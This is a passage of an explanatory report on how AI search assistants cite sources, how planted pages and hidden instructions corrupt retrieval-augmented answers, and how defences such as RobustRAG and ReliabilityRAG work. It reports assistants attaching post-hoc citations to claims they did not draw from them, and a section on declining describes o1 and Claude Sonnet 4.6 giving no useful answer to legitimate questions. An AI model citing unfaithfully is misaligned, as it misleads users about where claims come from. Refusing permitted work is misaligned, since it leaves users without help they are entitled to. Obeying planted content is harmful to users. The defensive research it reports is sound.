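Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one flawed citation. These rates are higher than the rate for single citations partly because an answer with a dozen links is counted if any one of them is flawed. A reader who checks one link and finds it sound therefore learns little about the others.

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although an ordinary Google search found each original in its first three results. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles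 but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The researchers ran each query once, and few people ask an assistant to identify an article from an excerpt, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger study of news answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The EBU described the study as a second round, building on research the BBC published that February, and said it was looking for ways to continue on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). No third round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

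### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and then search for pages that support it, so those pages can't have influenced the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such citations unfaithful by design. They define a citation as faithful only if the page supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

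A model that reads retrieved pages before it writes can still cite unfaithfully. It may know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then attach whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation looks the same as one to a page the model relied on, so they devised a test:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
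2. The researchers copy a few of the answer's cited words, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for them.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

If a model cited the passage it relied on, it should keep citing that passage when a different one is altered. Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage.

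Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and added a control that used the same passages without the planted words. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

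The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Because the model had cited all of these before the planting, the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them afterwards is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the planted words moved the citation 9% to 15% of the time on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 3% of the time on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

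These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+. The models differ, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the copied words, so the two studies don't give a general rate for current assistants. The test also detects only one kind of unfaithful citation. A model could pass if it ignored all its passages when writing its answer but always cited the one that best supported it.

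Researchers can test a page's influence more directly by removing it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one document at a time from what a search agent had read, then replayed the rest of its search. How useful a document seemed on its own was almost uncorrelated with how much removing it changed the outcome. For example, a page that doesn't contain the answer can still matter because it supplies a name for the agent's next search.

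The pages that assistants visit also differ from the ones they cite, according to research described in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026). An attacker could exploit this by planting a page with a false answer that the model then credits to a trusted source. *CiteShade* (2026) calls this attack citation laundering.

An unfaithful citation, one to a page the model didn't base its answer on, is still useful for checking a sentence if the page supports it. But it misleads a reader who wants to know where the claim came from. If a model learned a false claim in training and then cited a page that happens to agree, correcting that page wouldn't change what the model had learned.

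### Five pages with one source

Several citations can look like agreement between independent sources when they all repeat the same one. Suppose a manufacturer says in a press release that its new bicycle lock resisted an angle grinder for 30 minutes. Two news sites post the release, a trade magazine rewrites it, a blogger summarises the magazine's article, and a review site uses a language model to reword the blog post. An assistant then repeats the claim in one sentence and cites all five pages.

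All five cited pages support the sentence, so recall is 1 ÷ 1 and precision is 5 ÷ 5, both 100%, even though only the manufacturer has tested the lock.

The difference this makes is large. Suppose that any one test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a weak lock. The chance that a weak lock gets five favourable reports is then:

- **Five separate tests:** 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000
- **Five reports of one test:** 0.1, or one in ten
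- **Five reports of two tests**, if the magazine also tried the lock: 0.1² = 0.01, or one in 100

Even the one-in-ten figure depends on the test being honest. If the manufacturer made up the result, four more pages repeating it would not be evidence that it is true.

A reader can't tell which case applies by counting the links. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 396,188 citations from three assistants. ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to brands' own websites. Gemini cited about ten, and 83% of its citations went to sites the brands didn't own. Those sites may still have copied a company's text, so Gemini's sources may be less independent than they look. The Tow Center found a simpler version of the problem in news, where assistants sometimes linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals.

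A language model may also have written some of the cited pages. An audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ran 19,154 pages cited by four assistants through an AI-text detector, which labelled about 16% of them AI-generated, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written text can be accurate. But if a model wrote a page without a source, an assistant that cites it is citing another model's unsupported statement.

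### How often readers check

Few people open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 US adults. In the results quoted by Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

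That comparison doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, particularly questions. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Neither study recorded why people clicked, and some were presumably looking for more detail rather than checking the answer.

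Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant pages, found by a Google search after the chatbot wrote its answer, or links taken at random from other people's questions.

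Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one. People trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links, but more than those with none. The advantage over having no links disappeared when people checked the random ones. Those answers had an average trust score of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

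Participants moved the mouse over a citation link to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation, or 9.8%. They may have read the cited page for even fewer. Those who checked a link gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

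## Which methods of checking sources work?

Few readers open the links in an answer, so most checking has to happen before the answer reaches them. Developers can check sources when they choose training text, when a search returns pages, or while the model writes. Search engines and publishers can also make it harder to plant false pages. Nearly all of these methods compare a claim with other text, so they are weakest in a data void, where little other text exists.

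### Choosing and weighting training sources

The simplest defence is to leave unreliable websites out of the training data. This takes little effort, but it misses false text on other sites. In Waight and colleagues' study of Chinese web pages, most of the state-scripted wording appeared on such other sites.

A developer can also give trusted sites more weight by showing their pages to the model several times. The simple formula for competing text, *n* / (*n* + *m*), gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that 250 pages give a false date for a battle and 50 pages, all on trusted sites, give the true one. The probability of the false date is then:

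- **Without weighting:** 250 ÷ (250 + 50) = 83%
- **With trusted pages shown ten times:** 250 ÷ (250 + 500) = 33%
- **With the same weighting, but 25 of the false statements in comments on trusted sites:** (225 + 250) ÷ (225 + 250 + 500) = 49%

If nobody has published the true date, the false one gets 100% whatever the weights.

A model may also learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) invented two sources and marked each one's statements with its own random string of characters. Each statement linked an alias to a famous person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always matched one source's statements and never the other's. The researchers then trained the model on new statements from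 both sources, without any questions. When they tested it, the model made more use of the new statements from the reliable source.

The effect was small and inconsistent, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with statements from a third source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, but the model did better with the reliable source when they combined the two stages of training.

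Learned trust can also mislead a model. In another version of the experiment, the reliable source was sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. If the sources were still consistent enough, a false statement from the reliable source influenced the model more than a true one from the unreliable source. Favoring the reliable source is sensible on average, but it helps liars who publish under a trusted name, as scammers did with the Ashland Daily Tidings. It's also unclear how much models favor reliable sources in ordinary training. When Slocum and colleagues attributed their false facts to famous institutions, the models didn't absorb them any better.

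### Training a model to remember its sources

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model a record of its sources, which a model's weights normally lack. They gave each of 100,000 documents a short identifier and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents and identifiers together. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to follow each answer with the identifier of its source, and tested it on questions about the other half.

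The placement of the identifier made a big difference. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned to link it to the whole document and couldn't produce it for an individual fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. But repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary prose. Having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier avoided some of this damage but made its answers longer.

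The documents were also unusually easy to trace because they consisted of simple sentences about invented people, and each fact appeared in only one document. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. Repeating the title after each fact hardly worked on real text. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations named the right paper.

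Adding generated training text gave much better results. Some of this text contained questions about a named document, and some combined facts from several documents and cited each one. After training on it, the model named the right paper in 32.6% of its citations. In a separate test on invented documents, the model was still right about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did, so it wasn't just guessing from the titles.

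The extra text was about seven times as long as the original. A training run the size of *Olmo 3*'s would need roughly 42 trillion additional tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by teaching the model to cite only sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would help readers confirm good answers, but it would leave out the pages where a planted claim is most likely to appear.

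A model could still learn a false claim even if it recalled all its sources perfectly. If asked about bixonimania, it would correctly cite the fake preprint. A reader could then look up the preprint and find the jokes, which is better than an answer with no source. Widely copied claims are harder to trace. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates so that every document had one title, but differently worded copies of a hoax would presumably remain separate, and the model could cite any of them.

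### Answering from each page separately

When an assistant reads all its search results together, one persuasive page can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a system called RobustRAG that keeps the pages apart. One version works like this:

1. The system splits the retrieved pages into small groups, which can be single pages.
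2. The model answers the question from each group alone.
3. A program collects the keywords from these answers, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

This amounts to a vote, and a planted page can influence only its own group's vote. The table shows how two planted pages would affect the result if each page counted as a separate vote and pages that don't address the question were left out.

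| Pages read | Planted pages | Honest pages that answer | Honest pages that don't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | True answer wins 8–2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | True answer wins 3–2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | False answer wins 2–1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | False answer wins 2–1 |

Reading more pages therefore helps only if the extra pages answer the question. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that no person or machine can answer reliably from retrieved pages alone unless the useful honest pages outnumber the malicious ones.

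Larger groups let the model combine information from several pages, but they also let planted pages corrupt a larger share of the votes. If ten pages are split into five pairs, two planted pages in different pairs can corrupt two of the five votes, compared with two of ten when each page gets its own vote.

Within that limit, RobustRAG works well. In the researchers' tests, mostly with one malicious page among ten, it cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove mathematically that it would answer correctly whatever the malicious page contained. Unlike ordinary testing, this proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

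The keyword method loses a lot of information, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but then keeps whole pages. A second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes the final answer from those pages. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. In one five-page example, pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses 1, 2 and 3 because page 3 ranks above page 5.

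The table shows the percentage of recent-news questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from ten pages.

| System | No attack | Top page malicious | Tenth page malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

The malicious pages in this test contained hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar results for false statements. ReliabilityRAG's advantage was greater when the model wrote short biographies. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, about the same as ordinary retrieval, while RobustRAG scored 61.

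The two groups disagree about whether a page's rank is evidence of its reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers will find it hard to reach the top because search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues are probably right about popular searches, but using rank can make things worse in a data void, where a search finds few relevant pages. If it finds only two, with a planted page first and an honest one second, the two sets tie at one page each, and the tie-break selects the planted page because it ranks higher.

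Most of the tests also involve very few planted pages. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which describes a later method of combining answers, retrieves eight texts by default and makes 20% of them malicious, rounded down to one. Shen and colleagues tried more, and their method held up fairly well with up to 40% of the pages corrupted. But they had helped the defence in that test by removing every irrelevant page and putting the malicious ones at the bottom of the ranking.

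A vote also assumes that the voters are independent. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check would find nothing wrong with three differently worded pages by one author.

### How models weigh sources by name

Many models already prefer some kinds of source to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of records that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They measured how each model's answer changed when they attributed one record to, say, a government agency and the other to a social media user. Most of the models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

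These preferences would often help against a lone hoaxer, but they are easy to exploit. All the sources in the experiment were fictional. The researchers created newspapers by putting an invented place name into a template such as "The … Herald", and the models still relied on them. Storm-1516 uses much the same method when it names a website the "Flagstaff Post".

Models also often reversed their preferences when a less trusted source's claim appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. This is useful because propagandists rely heavily on repetition, but it doesn't help a model tell a real newspaper from an invented one.

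### Warnings and second looks

A developer can also tell the model to be careful. In their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues prompted three of the search agents to examine sources, cross-check claims and watch for hidden instructions, basing the prompt on published security guidelines. They also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, the AI agent program, with nearly default settings. The table shows how often the agents recommended the attacker's product.

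| Model | No added defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped every model, though attacks on Gemini 3 Flash still succeeded about a quarter of the time. OpenClaw helped two of the models, but it made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to a single page that seemed to come from an institution, raising that attack's success rate from 27% to 59%. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another. The researchers didn't find out which part of OpenClaw made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable.

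Asking a model to review its own answer also has limited value. Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its answers to consumer technology questions on a scale from 0 to 1. After successful attacks, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the same answers 0.30. After failed attacks, the ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. A different model is therefore a better reviewer, but a low score doesn't identify the false claim or supply the true one.

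A reviewer that searches for more evidence can find the same planted pages. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on automated fact-checkers. Some plant false evidence for the checker to retrieve, and some reword a claim so that the checker searches for the wrong thing. A second check is most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence, such as the medical knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used.

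Planted pages that are accurate can also pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues planted accurate pages about closely related questions, and they suggest that an AI company could publish such pages to lower its competitors' scores on public tests.

The false article in Shah and Ozgur's imaginary webs misled people far less often than it misled agents, even though the people didn't know whether they would see a false article. Shah and Ozgur suggest that software could make agents follow the habits of a careful reader, for instance by not letting an agent answer until it has found independent support. They didn't test this, and they noted that most recent defences for retrieval hadn't been tested against a false page at the top of the results.

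### Saying what the evidence is

An assistant that can't tell whether a claim is true can still tell the user where the claim comes from. For the hot-dog championship, a good answer would have been that the only source was the champion's own website, which is the most important fact about the claim. The assistant must also check where its sources got their information. For the 6 Nimmt! title, it would have found two pages and needed to notice that Wikipedia's paragraph cited the other page.

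*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out rules for grading how agents handle conflicting sources. An agent passes if it names the source it relies on and gives a good reason, such as preferring a regulator's approval letter to a blog post written before the approval. It also passes if it says the evidence is too weak to decide and describes what is missing. It fails if it gives a confident answer based on poor sources. Developers could use such rules to reward better answers during post-training.

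The rules treat authority and recency as signs of quality, and attackers imitate both. Lu and colleagues' planted documents presented a false answer as a recent correction supported by several institutions. An agent trained on these rules could pick such a document and explain its choice well. The user could at least read the explanation and check whether the institutions had supported the answer.

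Models vary greatly in how likely they are to decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as an option. This was often the best response, because two equally plausible records disagreed. The OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of about 1% or less. One Qwen model gave it 59% when the records had no sources and 46% when they did.

Assistants can also decline too often. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, o1 once used its tools ten times and then replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rejected every fake add-on in Chen and colleagues' test, also gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions when there was no attack. When the researchers made four of the tasks less risky, for example by asking for a summary of flight prices instead of automatic booking, Claude stopped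 dismissing OpenClaw as fake or unsafe but still gave no useful answer in three of them. An assistant that refuses whenever it lacks two good sources would avoid most hoaxes in data voids, but it would also fail to answer many honest questions about small companies and obscure places.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published general rules on how their models should treat sources. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to treat instructions found in web pages and other tool results as information rather than as orders, which helps against prompt injection but not against planted claims.

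### Google's spam rule

Search engines can act against spam before an assistant reads it. On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The earlier wording, quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only attempts to make content rank highly. Google can lower a site's ranking for spam or remove the site from its results. The change followed the BBC investigation in which Germain planted the hot-dog page, according to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026).

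PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the update confirmed that existing prohibitions apply to AI answers but added no new ones. The existing rules include bans on mass-producing unhelpful pages and on buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation. Enforcement may take longer. After Google banned a related practice in March 2024, it began acting on individual cases two months later and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool"), an account of the BBC's work, reports that testers could still get AI systems to repeat invented facts after the May update.

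The rule targets manipulation rather than falsehood, so an April Fool's article about computing bees breaks no spam rule. A well-written hoax that is meant to manipulate may show few signs of it that Google's software can detect. The rule also applies only to Google's search results, so other companies' assistants benefit only if they use those results.

Publishing on an established site can also help a false claim rank well, because Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of the site. Google has a policy against outsiders publishing on a respected site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but the policy's examples of acceptable content include press-release services, forums and comment sections. These are among the easiest places for an outsider to put a claim.

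### Wikipedia's safeguards and signed records

Wikipedia relies mostly on people noticing false claims. Automatic filters and bots catch crude vandalism, administrators can restrict editing on articles that attract bad edits, and any reader can challenge a claim that lacks a published source. These measures work best on pages that many people watch, unlike the one Stoner edited. If somebody had applied a rule requiring an independent source, they would have caught Stoner's claim.

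Cryptographic signatures address the narrower problem of proving who published something. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded in 2021 whose early members included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a record to a file, describing the file's origin and edits. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use a public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

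Signing could help against forgeries such as the article falsely attributed to Le Point. If the magazine signed everything it published, a checker could treat an unsigned article with its logo as suspect. For now, most genuine content has no signature, and many websites strip the record from uploaded files, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. The standard has also been used mainly for images, video and audio, while most planted claims are plain text.

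A valid signature shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. Germain could have signed the hot-dog page, and the signature would have confirmed that Germain wrote it. Signatures could still improve a vote among pages by revealing that several have the same publisher, but an attacker can sign each page with a different identity or leave them all unsigned.

### The dispute over trust lists

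Many of these defences work better with a list of reliable sources, because the system can then discount an invented newspaper however professional it looks. The objection is that such lists favour established outlets and give power to whoever keeps them. A new local website may be the only honest source on a town council, yet it will have no rating, few readers and a low rank.

Rating and ranking sources has led to legal disputes. In December 2023 The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative American news sites, joined the state of Texas in suing the US State Department, alleging that it had supported ratings by NewsGuard and GDI that cost the sites readers and income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's policy on third-party content on established sites, PPC Land reports. Google can now penalise such pages in search results outside the European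 Economic Area, but within it Google ranks them separately from the host site. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

The best reply is that assistants rank sources even without a written list. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study had a fairly consistent order of preference, but nobody had published it and no outlet could appeal against it. A public list with reasons and a way to challenge them would be easier to correct. Wikipedia's editors keep a similar list. They discuss disputed sources openly and record the results, such as their 2017 decision that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable.

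This reply answers the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about favouritism. Established outlets do make fewer things up than anonymous websites, but several British newspapers printed "Brazilian aardvark". A developer can limit the harm to small sites by using a list to weight sites rather than ban them. The AI system would then favour a high-rated page over a low-rated one that contradicts it, but could still answer from the low-rated page, with a warning, when nothing better exists. The evidence for bans is also weak, since blocking listed sites made little difference in GDI's test.

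A single score for each website is also too crude. Most of Schuster and colleagues' models put government agencies first, which is reasonable for a birth date or a building's height but a poor way to judge whether an agency's own government treats its critics fairly. A useful list would have to record which questions each source can be trusted on, which takes far more work than rating whole sites.
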